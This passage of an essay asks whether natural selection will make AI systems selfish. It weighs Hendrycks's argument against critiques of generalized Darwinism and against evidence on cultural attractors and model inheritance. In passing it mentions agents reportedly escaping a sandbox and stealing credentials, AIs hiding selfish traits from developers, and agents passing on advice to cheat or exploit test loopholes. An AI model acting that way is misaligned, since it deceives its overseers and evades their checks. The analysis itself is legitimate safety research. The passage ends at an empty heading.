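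The claim about agents is the weakest part of the reading. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues said that these models simply sample and generate text and images, and that making them larger would not turn them into agents. That is hard to reconcile with coding agents that rewrite themselves or agents that reportedly broke out of a sandbox and stole credentials. A library catalog does neither of these things, but the comparison with markets survives this objection, because a market can also do great harm without wanting anything.

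It also brings the rival reading closer to *Gradual Disempowerment* than its authors' tone suggests. Both groups worry about institutions that work badly for people, and neither group's argument depends on AIs having evil motives. They disagree about whether people will remain necessary. Farrell and colleagues think that imitation is useless without someone to invent new things, and that today's models depend on people for this. Kulveit and colleagues expect AIs to take over that role too.

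| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions serve people less well as they need them less, even when AIs obey their owners. | Heavily automated states and companies go on responding to voters and customers. |
| Third replicator | More and more digital material spreads without anyone choosing or wanting it. | Human approval continues to determine what lasts. |
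| AI cumulative culture | Progress speeds up as AIs share and keep what they learn, even if single models improve slowly. | Combining their experience adds little. |
| Cultural technology | Culture becomes more uniform unless people design against it, and groups fight over who profits. | AIs keep making important discoveries with less and less human material or guidance. |

More uniform writing would not distinguish between these readings, because a model that favors common phrases could produce much the same prose as a population of AIs that favor machine-friendly ones. A style that readers dislike and companies try to remove would be more informative if it kept returning because models rate it highly and train on each other's work. In that case, people would still use the technology but no longer decide what it passes on.

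## The argument that generalized Darwinism explains too little

Hendrycks applies variation, selection and inheritance to AI systems, and Blackmore applies them to digital information in general. Since the early 2000s, economists and philosophers have argued about whether extending these principles beyond biology explains anything or only redescribes what specialists already know. The debate has mostly been about firms, but much of it also applies to AI.

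### A generalization or an analogy

The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen, leading defenders of generalized Darwinism, describe "complex population systems" in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism* (2006). The members of such a system vary, wear out or die, and need resources that are locally scarce. They can also keep solutions to their problems and pass some of those solutions on. Both species and business firms fit this description. Hodgson and Knudsen claim that any explanation of how such a system changes must cover where its variety comes from, how useful information lasts, and why some members survive or get copied more than others.

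AI systems fit the description imperfectly. A deployed model needs chips and electricity, which are scarce. But unlike an extinct species, a model that has gone unused for years can be run again if its weights were saved.

A common objection is that firms have nothing like genes. Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues (2008) reply in *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* that this confuses generalization with analogy. The Phillips Machine, which simulated an economy by running water through tubes, relied on an analogy, so it is fair to object wherever money and water behave differently. The laws of motion are a generalization, and they apply to both planets and billiard balls despite how different the two are. Reproduction also varies enormously within biology, from bacteria to plants that clone themselves through their roots, so a principle loose enough to cover all of that may also cover firms.

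Hodgson and Knudsen say that the principles are always necessary but never sufficient. For example, natural selection alone can't explain why some birds are dull and others colorful. Biologists also have to know that dull feathers hide some birds from predators, while bright ones help others attract mates.

Hodgson and Knudsen imagine a world where parents pass on everything they acquire during their lives. Babies would be born wrinkled and with their parents' injuries, unless something prevented harmful changes from being passed on. They think only selection could prevent this, so even a theory in which learned improvements are inherited needs selection.

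This argument works partly because Aldrich and colleagues define selection so broadly. If some customs last longer than others, they write, any explanation "must come under the general rubric of selection". By this definition, a developer who deletes a faulty model is selecting, and so are customers who stop paying for one. Aldrich and colleagues exclude pure luck, but it is hard to think of any other lasting difference in survival that would count against the principles.

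### What the critics find missing

In *Can Darwinism Be "Generalized" and of What Use Would This Be?*, Levit, Hossfeld and Witt (2011) argue that the three abstract principles never separated Darwin's followers from their rivals. Supporters of orthogenesis, for instance, thought that variation in each lineage ran in only one direction, but they often accepted selection as well. The paper's more serious complaint is that explaining any actual case takes specific hypotheses, which don't follow from the principles, "nor are they more easily found on that basis".

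Both sides agree that the principles are insufficient, but they disagree about whether the framework helps people find good hypotheses. Aldrich and colleagues think it does, because it forces researchers to say exactly what varies and what gets copied, and to study how the present developed from the past. It also suggests questions. For example, new species often form when a group becomes isolated, and so do new languages, so an economist might look for new kinds of firm in isolated markets. Levit and colleagues looked for evidence that the framework had improved explanations in economics and found little.

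An earlier exchange shows why they were dissatisfied. Ulrich Witt, the economist among them, had argued that culture changes mainly because new ideas spread, and that selection matters less. Aldrich and colleagues answered that Witt was only claiming that the transmission term in the Price equation is larger than the selection term, and that evidence would have to settle this. Their answer is reasonable, but a framework compatible with either result doesn't predict which one we will see.

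Scholz and Reydon (2013), in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism*, complain that supporters of generalized Darwinism don't say clearly what they want to explain. "Change in an industry" could refer to the variety of firms, the places where each kind operates, or how quickly firms open and close. Predictions about selfish AI can be just as unclear. They might mean that most systems will be selfish, that the most influential ones will be, or that a typical system will become a little more selfish each year. A survey of AI systems could confirm one and refute the others.

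Scholz and Reydon also object to how generalized Darwinists define populations. Generalized Darwinists usually treat a population of firms as a set of similar firms, such as all the consumer banks in a region. Biologists treat a population as a group of organisms that breed with one another, whether or not they look alike. If banks belong to a population because they are similar, a bank that changes too much drops out of it, so evolution within the population can never explain a new kind of bank. Scholz and Reydon place the burden of proof on those who want to extend Darwinism.

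The philosopher Thomas Reydon returns to this objection in *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking* (2025), drawing on a longer paper he published with Scholz in 2015. He concedes that biologists often use looser definitions themselves and that generalized Darwinists might still find suitable populations.

The definition matters for AI. Suppose the share of chatbots that flatter their users rises from 20% to 40% in two years. Flattering chatbots may have had more successors, developers may have retrained honest chatbots to flatter, or new companies may have entered the market with flattering chatbots. Only the first is selection, and we can't determine from the figures alone which one happened. Researchers could avoid the problem by tracking descent, for example by following every model built from one set of public weights. This is harder with commercial models, whose makers borrow ideas from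 each other and keep their methods secret.

### A style of thinking

Reydon's broader criticism is that Lewontin's conditions specify when natural selection will occur but not how it proceeds. Scientists have successfully moved other models between fields. The Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, now also describes segregation in cities, but researchers who use it this way have to match each of its variables to something in a city. Reydon argues that biology has no general model of evolution that other fields could apply like this. Microbes and gorillas, for example, evolve through very different mixtures of selection, chance, mutation and migration. Some evolution involves no selection at all, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that selection is always necessary. Lewontin himself said in 2010 that his outline left out "an immense amount of biology".

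According to Reydon, other fields actually borrow a style of thinking from Darwinism. When human design can't fully explain something's form, people who think this way look for the process that produced it and the history that made it possible, since every new form has to start from an older one. *The Explanatory Scope of Generalized Darwinism*, the final report of a project on the same subject supported by the German Research Foundation (DFG), reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers found that no core of Darwinism had survived throughout its history, that no formulation of it explains best, and that none minimizes the risk of harm to society.

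This view is closer to the defenders' position than it sounds, because Hodgson and Knudsen also call generalized Darwinism "more a meta-theoretical framework than a complete theory". But Hendrycks uses the principles to argue that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. A style of thinking can help researchers decide where to look, but it can't establish that conclusion.

Reydon's criticism applies to some arguments about AI and evolution more than others. Engineers who build evolutionary algorithms, such as Promptbreeder, design them to meet Lewontin's conditions, but someone who says that the AI market evolves has to show that the market meets them. Reydon also doesn't count dual inheritance theory as an extension of Darwinism to a new field, because it studies the evolution of a biological species with a second channel of inheritance. His criticism therefore applies less to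 the arguments about culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* than to predictions about a population of AI models.

### When the conditions hold and nothing changes

The Price equation can't fill the gap. Because it is an identity, it is true whichever traits spread. This is easier to see if we split the covariance in the selection term into two factors, as Godfrey-Smith does:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

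Here $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is how much the trait varies, and $\beta$ is how much fitness rises on average with each extra unit of the trait. In the earlier example, where corner-cutting systems had a fitness of 1.5 and the rest 1.0, $\beta$ is 0.5. Suppose instead that customers dislike cutting corners, and the fitness of these systems is only 0.8. Then $\beta$ is −0.2, and their share falls from 40% to about 35% in one generation, even if every successor resembles its parent. The equation describes both markets equally well. Hendrycks uses it to support his argument, but he needs evidence about AI to show that $\beta$ is positive for selfishness.

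Even a positive $\beta$ together with heredity doesn't guarantee change, as Brandon's wealth example showed. Godfrey-Smith adds another case of six individuals who reproduce asexually, three of them short (height 1) and three tall (height 2).

| Individuals | Height | Offspring | Average height of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short | 1 | 1 each | 1 |
| Two tall | 2 | 1 each | 2 |
| One tall | 2 | 7 | 1.57 |

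All three of Lewontin's conditions hold. Height varies, tall individuals have three offspring on average while short ones have one, and tall parents tend to have taller offspring. But suppose four of the most fertile parent's seven offspring are tall and three are short. The next generation then has six tall and six short members, so the average height is still 1.5. The selection term (+0.25) and the transmission term (−0.25) cancel.

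Something similar could happen with AI if the most popular systems attract the most scrutiny. If "tall" is replaced with "deceptive", the table describes six AI designs. The two obscure deceptive designs each have one deceptive successor. The popular one has seven successors, but users complain about it, so its developers remove the deception from three of them. Deception helps designs spread and usually passes to their successors, but the share of deceptive designs stays at half.

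A researcher could easily overestimate the heredity of deception. Averaged over the three deceptive designs, 86% of a design's successors are deceptive. But only six of the nine successors, or 67%, are deceptive, because most of the nine come from the popular design, and its successors are less often deceptive. To predict what will spread, researchers should give the most weight to the designs that people copy most. The simple average could also be too low, for example if a company depends on its best-selling deceptive AI and is afraid to change it.

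The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose analysis Godfrey-Smith discusses, concludes from such cases that natural selection requires a connection between a parent's fitness and its offspring's traits. Tall parents may have more offspring, and tall parents may have taller offspring, yet the parents with the most offspring may not be the ones with the tallest. Godfrey-Smith disagrees that selection requires this connection. Suppose all the parents are the same height, but those with the most offspring happen to have tall ones. This meets Okasha's requirement, but selection can't have favored tall parents because there weren't any. Still, whether the most widely copied AI systems have selfish successors is worth checking directly.

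Selection can also be strong without pushing a trait in either direction. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, individuals of medium height have the most offspring, but some of those offspring are short or tall, so the mix of heights stays the same. An AI agent that gives up too soon is useless, and one that never gives up may run up large bills. Customers might therefore prefer moderately persistent agents, while developers keep trying more and less persistent versions. There would then be variation, heredity and intense competition, but agents wouldn't become more persistent on average.

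Godfrey-Smith concludes that people want a short statement of natural selection both to cover every real case and to work as a recipe that predicts change. No simple recipe can do both, because a statement broad enough to cover every case won't predict much. The argument that selection will make AI selfish needs both a definition broad enough to include AI and a reliable prediction about which traits will spread.

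### From three conditions to selfish AI

We need at least five more hypotheses to get from "AI meets Lewontin's conditions" to "the most influential AIs will be selfish and dangerous". Hendrycks says something in support of each.

| Extra hypothesis | What Hendrycks offers | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish behavior itself helps an AI spread. | An agent that breaks rules when nobody will notice has more options than one that never does. | Fines and lost customers cost more than the agent gains. |
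| The successors of the most copied AIs stay selfish. | AIs learn to hide selfish traits from developers. | Popular AIs get the most testing and correction. |
| Selfishness keeps its advantage as it becomes common. | Companies that refuse to delegate to AIs lose to rivals. | Users and regulators react once they have been cheated often enough. |
| Selection outweighs luck and market power. | Many kinds of AI compete hard and change quickly. | A few companies dominate because they own the chips or the operating systems. |
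| Selfish AIs do serious harm. | AIs will be much more capable than people. | The harm resembles that of earlier machines that replaced workers. |

If each hypothesis had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only about a third of the time. They probably aren't independent, since fierce competition would make several of them more likely at once, and a one-in-three chance of disaster would still be alarming. But the calculation shows why someone could find every part of the argument plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. It also shows that Hendrycks's argument has real content, in its claims about fines, testing, markets and the abilities of AI, which people can check without settling whether markets are Darwinian.

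Levit and colleagues' complaint that the Darwinian framework doesn't make hypotheses easier to find seems too strong for AI. Thinking about populations suggests possibilities that are easy to overlook. For example, withdrawing faulty systems may reduce their share less than repairing them does, and imperfect screening may favor the AIs that are best at hiding. But these ideas came from simple models with assumed numbers, and the framework gives no reason to believe those numbers.

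### Responsibility

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has a different objection, about responsibility. In a 2025 blog post, *Engineering and Responsibility*, she rejects the phrase "human-AI co-evolution" and says she dislikes biological metaphors for engineered systems. She writes that engineering gives us "a different kind of responsibility" from the one we have towards true evolution. She extends this even to AI's effects on human genes, because people can be aware of what they are doing.

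Her objection suggests that evolutionary language risks leaving out the people who made the decisions. "Chatbots evolved to flatter their users" sounds like something that just happened. "The company kept the version that users rated highest, and that version flattered them" may describe the same events, but it makes clear whom to hold responsible. Hodgson and Knudsen would deny that they are using a metaphor, but the risk remains, because a literally true description can also leave people out.

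Their better reply is that people's intentions often don't explain the outcome. Nobody planned the English language or the common law, though both came from the deliberate acts of many people. Even when a breeder chooses which animals to keep, we can ask where the breeder's preferences came from and whether rivals with other preferences will do better. Similarly, AI companies that only want to please their users could fill the market with flattering chatbots. To understand why, we have to study the competition between them as well as each company's plans.

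Explaining an unplanned outcome doesn't excuse anyone. Once a company knows that user ratings reward flattery, it has less excuse for relying on them, because it can foresee the result. Reydon's account of evolutionary thinking also suggests a sensible limit on its use. If engineers deliberately add a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons, their intention is enough to explain it. Evolutionary thinking is more useful for explaining traits that nobody meant to create, provided that the explanation includes the people who noticed those traits and decided to keep them.

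## Are AI traits inherited faithfully enough for selection to add up?

Selection can occur even when later versions only slightly resemble earlier ones, but its effects may not accumulate much. Suppose selection raises a trait by 10 points in every generation, and each new generation keeps a fixed share of the total gain over the original level. If it keeps 90%, the trait levels off 90 points above where it began. If it keeps half, the trait levels off at 10 points above, however long selection continues. Hendrycks's prediction therefore depends on how much of a selfish trait carries over from one AI system to the next. Researchers who study culture have argued about the same problem since the 1990s, because people copy one another inaccurately.

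### Copying and reconstruction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in 1996 that people seldom copy ideas. They see or hear evidence of what another person thinks, and rebuild the idea using what they already know. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes will usually write the correct spelling without thinking. Similarly, a child can imitate the sound of "dog" but has to work out the meaning, including whether it covers cats or only terriers.

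If people rebuild an idea in similar ways, their versions converge on what Sperber calls a cultural attractor. Children learn the word "red" from different samples, but human color vision makes one shade stand out, so they end up with nearly the same idea of red. A tradition can therefore last for centuries without anyone copying it accurately.

Claidière and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary community that borrows the Latin word "data". Each use of "dar-ta" leads to five more uses of "dar-ta" and four of "day-ta", which sounds more English. Each use of "day-ta" leads to five more of "day-ta" but only 0.1 of "dar-ta". The two pronunciations are equally good at reproducing themselves, yet "day-ta" rises from almost nothing to 86% of uses. "Dar-ta" has more descendants if we count both kinds, 9 against 5.1, so the selection term in the Price equation favors it. It loses ground because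 four of its nine descendants are "day-ta".

Claidière and colleagues treat selection as the special case of attraction in which items mostly affect how common their own type becomes. They accept that this happens but see no evidence that culture generally works this way. If AI resembles culture as they describe it, the habits that training tends to produce could matter more than which systems customers choose.

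### Henrich and Boyd's reply

Henrich and Boyd had already answered Sperber's earlier work in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002). They accept for the sake of argument that ideas vary continuously, that people copy them badly and that attractors are strong, then use three models to show that selection can still be important.

The first model concerns beliefs about the Moon. A person with $x = 0$ thinks the Moon is a conscious being, and a person with $x = 1$ thinks it is a big rock. Mixed beliefs are possible but harder to hold in mind. In each round, everyone observes somebody else, guesses what that person believes, and adopts the guess. The guess shifts towards whichever attractor is on the same side of a threshold $m$:

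$$\Delta x = \begin{cases} -\beta_0\, x & \text{if } x < m \\ \beta_1 (1-x) & \text{if } x > m \end{cases}$$

People prefer to learn from those with higher $x$, perhaps because those people are more successful, and this preference creates selection. A person's chance of being chosen is proportional to $1 + sx$, where $s$ is small compared with the $\beta$s.

Henrich and Boyd then divide the population at $m$ and apply the Price equation within each group. The attractors dominate there, so one group soon has beliefs close to 0 and the other close to 1. After that, the only thing left to change is the share $p$ of people in the second group:

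$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p\,(w_1 - \bar{w})}{\bar{w}} = \frac{s\,p(1-p)}{1+sp}$$

This is the standard equation for selection between two types that copy themselves perfectly, even though nobody in the model copies perfectly. In Henrich and Boyd's simulation, $\beta$ is 0.5, $s$ is 0.05 and $m$ is 0.6. Attraction halves the distance to the nearest attractor in each round, so after five rounds only about 3% remains. About 40% of people start on the rock side. Selection is the weaker force, but it decides the outcome because attraction has soon brought everyone close to an attractor. It multiplies the odds in favor of the rock by 1.05 a round, and takes a little over 50 rounds to bring the rock's share to 90%.

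Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) explain in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* that Claidière and Sperber objected in 2007 to two of the model's assumptions. The first is that the belief selection favors is an attractor. If people most admired a mixed view of the Moon, the population would still end up at one of the extremes. The second is that nobody leaves an attractor, which matters a great deal when selection is weak. If 5% of those who learned from rock-believers switched to the other extreme in each round, and nobody switched back, that would cancel the 5% advantage.

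Both objections would matter for AI. Suppose users like an assistant that flatters them slightly, but training reliably produces only blunt assistants and fawning ones. Users' choices could determine which of the two becomes common, but couldn't produce the slightly flattering assistant they want.

In Henrich and Boyd's second model, strong attractors leave only two possible beliefs, and learners mistake one for the other 20% of the time. If each learner copied one person, a belief that everyone held would fall to 80% after one round and keep falling towards half. But if learners observe ten people and adopt the belief that seems most common, only about 2% get it wrong. The population can thus preserve a belief that individuals copy badly. To produce lasting change, selection still has to be about as strong as the remaining errors, and Henrich and Boyd think selection that strong is realistic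 for culture. The majority rule would also work against a selfish trait while it was rare.

In the third model, $N$ learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse by an amount $\alpha$, but their attempts vary, and a lucky few do better. If $\beta$ now measures the spread of the attempts, average skill changes by

$$\Delta\bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

In the model, skill improves over generations if there are enough learners. This takes more than 83 learners when the typical loss in copying is five times the spread in their results, and more than 12,000 when it is ten times the spread. Varied mistakes help because the next generation copies only the best result. AI developers can produce thousands of variants and keep one, so poor inheritance may not protect us from a trait that helps systems win. But the model assumes that everyone can identify the best performer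 and learns only from that one.

### Reconciliation and the decline of memetics

Acerbi and Mesoudi think the two camps mostly study different parts of the same process. They distinguish a broad sense of "attraction", which covers any directional change in culture, from a narrow sense, which covers only changes people make while passing something on. The narrow sense seems to them identical to guided variation, which Boyd and Richerson included in their models from the start. After a 2014 meeting of the rival groups, Claidière similarly wrote in *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop* that calling their approaches alternative theories gives the wrong impression.

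How faithfully people copy depends on what they are copying. Parents choose babies' names from existing ones and rarely alter them, while storytellers reword *Cinderella* every time. People have to copy a Windsor knot closely because one wrong step out of ten can spoil it. Fidelity also depends on how much detail we count. The plot of *Cinderella* survives a retelling that changes most of the sentences. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe Facebook users who copied and pasted messages by hand, with the text changing about 11% of the time. Some of the changes were political. For example, conservatives turned a message about affording health insurance into one against government involvement.

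In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) still sees a disagreement, because he thinks culture depends mainly on abilities such as argument and selective trust, whose purpose may not be to copy anything faithfully. This claim is about human minds and needn't hold for computers.

Memetics came out of the debate worse than either camp. It made the strongest claim, that culture consists of units that replicate much as genes do. Sperber's side denied that most ideas replicate, and Henrich and Boyd showed that selection can work even if they don't. The unit was also hard to identify. A folktale exists both in people's memories and in public tellings. Claidière and colleagues point out that each produces the other, and that there is nothing like the line of egg and sperm cells that carries genes. The *Journal of Memetics* ran only from 1997 to 2005. In *Hanging On To The Edges*,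 Nettle (2017) argues that cultural cases resemble genetics to such different degrees that a single Darwinian theory of culture may not be possible.

### What AI systems inherit

The ways AI systems inherit traits span nearly the whole range from exact copying to reconstruction. The table ranks the main ones by how closely the new system's behavior is likely to resemble the old one's.

| Route | What passes on | Likely fidelity |
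|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Every number in the model | Exact |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | The parent's weights, partly altered | High, except where the training changes behavior |
| Distillation (training a student model on a teacher's outputs) | Whatever the student picks up from the outputs | Medium, and often higher if both come from the same base model |
| Reused data and code | The materials and methods of training | Exact for the files, looser for behavior |
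| Imitated designs | An idea from a paper or a rival's product | Low, since developers have to rebuild it |

Copied weights are closer to Dawkins's idea of a replicator than any tune or catchphrase is. But selection among exact copies can only make some releases more common than others, without making any release more selfish. Selfishness can build up only if it is passed on through the less faithful kinds of copying that produce new variants.

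### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using records of which model each developer started from. Some family trees are nearly 40 generations deep. One begins with an IBM model that had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own.

Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing models' descriptive tags, such as license, languages and task. Fine-tuned models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, so there is some heredity. But siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. They must have been changing in the same direction, because random copying errors would have made each sibling differ from the parent in its own way, leaving it closer to the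 parent than to the other siblings.

Licenses show how strong this tendency is. Across about 320,000 parent-child pairs of models, the child's license differed from its parent's 15% of the time. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the 20 most common licenses that accounted for 84% of the changes, mostly from restrictive licenses to more permissive ones, even where the change may have broken the original license's terms. Tasks changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fitted a single order. Many models also dropped other languages in favor of English.

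These results support Henrich and Boyd on heredity and Sperber on the direction of change. If licenses changed at a steady rate of 15% per generation, about 44% of lineages would keep the same license through five generations, so selection could still act on license differences. But if developers consistently change licenses in the same direction, those changes could easily outweigh a small difference in how many descendants each license leaves.

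The study provides less evidence about selfishness, because it tracks tags rather than behavior. Hugging Face's software writes some descriptions automatically, and a developer who uploads twenty versions of a model with the same settings creates twenty similar siblings. A model could also keep its parent's behavior under completely new tags. The most relevant result may be the loss of restrictions, since a safety rule that exists only in a license could disappear in the same way.

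### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered a less visible form of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They then train a student model on only the answers that contain nothing but numbers. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes says cats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when student and teacher come from the same model.

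A developer who reads the training data and removes everything objectionable could therefore still pass on an unwanted trait. This supports the view that traits can persist without anyone intending to copy them. It is worrying because companies often use one model to produce training data for another.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile, however. It appeared when they trained a small adapter of the right size and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on context. One model normally named the wolf as its favorite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time if the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, but only 12.9% of the time if the researchers left the instructions out. They call the effect an artifact of the training method, but they tested only open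 models. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, whose training methods are secret.

A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teacher models preferences for particular colors, animals or cities and measured which answers became more likely in the students. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

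This looks like Sperber's example of children learning "red", because the student's preference shifted from an unusual shade to a more basic one. But Zhao and Zhong tested only one step from teacher to student, and an attractor should keep pulling a trait toward it over many steps. Their result still suggests that developers who look only for the teacher's exact fault may miss a related one in the student. For example, a habit of hiding mistakes might reappear as a habit of exaggerating success, though both habits are much more complex than a color preference.

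### Chains of language models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested for attractors more directly in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave a text to a language model, passed its version to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step they measured the text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

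Perez and colleagues then fitted a straight line relating each text's final score to its starting score. A slope of 1 would mean that the differences between texts survived, and a slope of 0 would mean that every text ended with the same score. Suppose a text's final difficulty score is 8 plus 0.2 times its starting score. A text that starts at 20 ends at 12, one that starts at 5 ends at 9, and the attractor is at 10, the only score that would stay the same. They define an attractor's strength as 1 minus the absolute value of the slope, which is 0.8 here.

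Attractors appeared in every condition, but the definition is loose enough that even a slope of 0.95 counts as a weak attractor. The differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was weakest when models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they could continue it as they liked. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost nothing. The models also differed in ways that one step didn't reveal. In one condition, Mistral-7B began less toxic than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B was much less toxic.

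These results favor Sperber on how AI models change what they pass on. They don't show that attraction would outweigh selection, because each text had exactly one successor and the texts didn't compete. Henrich and Boyd's first model suggests that competition might add selection between attractors. Different AI models had attractors in different places, so customers who chose between models would also be choosing between attractors.

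Even a slight bias in learning can grow over generations. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which small neural networks taught each other invented words for quantities over 300 generations. The networks learned words like "at least three", which stay true as the quantity grows, slightly more easily than words like "an even number of". Their languages started with random meanings and came to consist of the easier kind.

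Something similar happens when the models themselves change. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) follows language models through ten generations of learning from model-written text. Five runs became more alike, and a measure of the difference between them fell from 0.042 to 0.019. All five ended with more regular grammar and less variety. Filtering the text for quality slowed the convergence, so selection could counteract the attractor, at least for a while.

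Inherited information need not drift when learners can test it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which people played unfamiliar video games with only two lives each and left a message for the next player. Chains of eight players improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. An AI agent that inherits notes on how to finish a job also gets feedback on whether they work. If the notes recommend cheating and it works, later agents may keep that advice because it works, just as they would keep good advice.

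### Selfishness without ancestors

An attractor limits how far selection can push a trait, because each new version moves partway back towards the attractor. Whether this protects people depends on where the attractor is. The chains of rewritten text moved towards politeness, which companies train for and much of the training data may favor. But training might also repeatedly produce a selfish habit. If exploiting a loophole is the easiest way to score well on a common kind of test, models from unrelated families could all learn to do it without inheriting it.

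Withdrawing a faulty model and all its descendants would remove an inherited fault, but a fault that training recreates would return in the next model family. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing the descendants of a deceptive model with unrelated models that had similar training. If deception were equally common in both groups, there would be little inherited difference for selection to act on, and developers would have to change their training methods because choosing which models to keep would not be enough.

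## Does selection still work the same way when designers plan ahead?

Developers who find a fault in a model can change how they train the next one. They then shape the variation as well as select from it, and unlike random mutation, their changes are aimed at a result. Biologists and economists have long disagreed about how much this kind of planning changes evolution. In 2026, researchers published two mathematical models that bear on AI systems designing their own successors.

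### Breeding with and without a plan

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin distinguished two ways in which people change a breed. In methodical selection, the breeder has a definite aim. Sir John Sebright, for example, used to say that he could produce any given feather on a pigeon in three years, but needed six for the head and beak. In unconscious selection, people change a breed without intending to. Someone who keeps pointers breeds from the best dogs just to have good ones, and Darwin was sure that centuries of such choices would change the breed.

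Unconscious selection can produce unexpected results. Two farmers, Buckley and Burgess, kept flocks of Leicester sheep from the same original stock and bred them pure for more than fifty years. The flocks ended up so different that they looked like separate varieties. Even breeders who had a plan could not see far ahead. Darwin wrote that whoever first chose a pigeon with a slightly larger tail never dreamed of what its descendants would become.

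Darwin also described two limits on breeders. They can select only among variations that nature has already produced, and they can hardly select anything that isn't visible from the outside. AI developers have partly escaped the first limit, because they can make many of the variations they want, but the second still applies because they judge models mainly by their behavior.

### The dispute over Lamarck

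The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck believed that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Biologists now reject this for genes, but many writers think culture works this way, since people teach what they have learned. An article on OpEdNews attributes this view to the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, quoting his 1987 statement that cultural evolution "needs laws of its own".

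Gould (1984) explains in *Challenges to Neo-Darwinism* that Darwinians can call selection the creative force in evolution only because genetic variation is random with respect to the traits selection favors. If smaller animals start to do better, mutation keeps producing larger and smaller animals around the average, as it did before, so selection has to supply the direction. By the same reasoning, selection deserves less of the credit when designers aim their changes at a goal.

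Hodgson and Knudsen reply that planning doesn't make selection unnecessary. They cite Campbell's later argument that reliable foresight has to come from knowledge people have already tested, so nobody can tell in advance whether something genuinely new will work. The economist John R. Commons held that institutions evolve by artificial rather than natural selection. Hodgson and Knudsen answer that institutions that plan still compete with one another, and some fail whatever their members intended. Similarly, an AI company can plan a model carefully and still find that nobody wants it.

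Hodgson also thinks the word "Lamarckian" is misleading. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian* (2011), he argues that the term makes sense only if we can separate the copied instructions from the body they help build, and if a change in the body gets back into the instructions. A dog that catches fleas from another dog, for example, hasn't inherited an acquired characteristic. The spread of ideas is similar if ideas are features of the people who hold them, but it is ordinary copying if ideas are the instructions.

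The term "Lamarckian" fits AI better than it fits culture, because developers can separate a model's weights from the system that uses them. Suppose an AI agent finds a shortcut while working for a customer. At first the shortcut exists only in the record of that job. If the company trains the next version on that record, the shortcut enters the weights, and every copy of the new version has it, much as Lamarck's followers imagined animals inheriting traits their parents had acquired.

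Changes of this kind can make a trait universal without any selection for it. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five members of the previous generation. He compared three cases:

| Who attracts learners | How learners change the songs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singers of simple songs | No change on average | Songs become simpler |
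| Singers picked at random | They forget details and simplify | Songs become simpler |
| Singers of complicated songs, who have prestige | They simplify even more | Songs become simpler |

The average song changed in almost the same way in all three cases. Selection explains the change in the first case, plays no part in the second and works against it in the third. Hodgson and Knudsen could answer that selection shaped the human minds that simplify songs, which is true but only a remote explanation of why the songs changed. Similarly, AI developers who all train for the same trait could make it common even if customers slightly preferred models without it.

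### Cowen's complaint

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks's paper in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He complained that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% without a formal model, though biology and economics have many models he could have adapted.

Cowen wanted any such model to include consumer choice and contracts. People will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Some might want ruthless assistants, but Cowen pointed out that he doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires. People can also use contracts that reward AIs for good results, as employers do with workers whose effort they can't observe directly. If the AIs did no useful work, people could stop investing in them.

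Formal models now exist, though the two below address only part of his complaint. They include a judge who decides which designs to favor, but no contracts.

### A tree of designs

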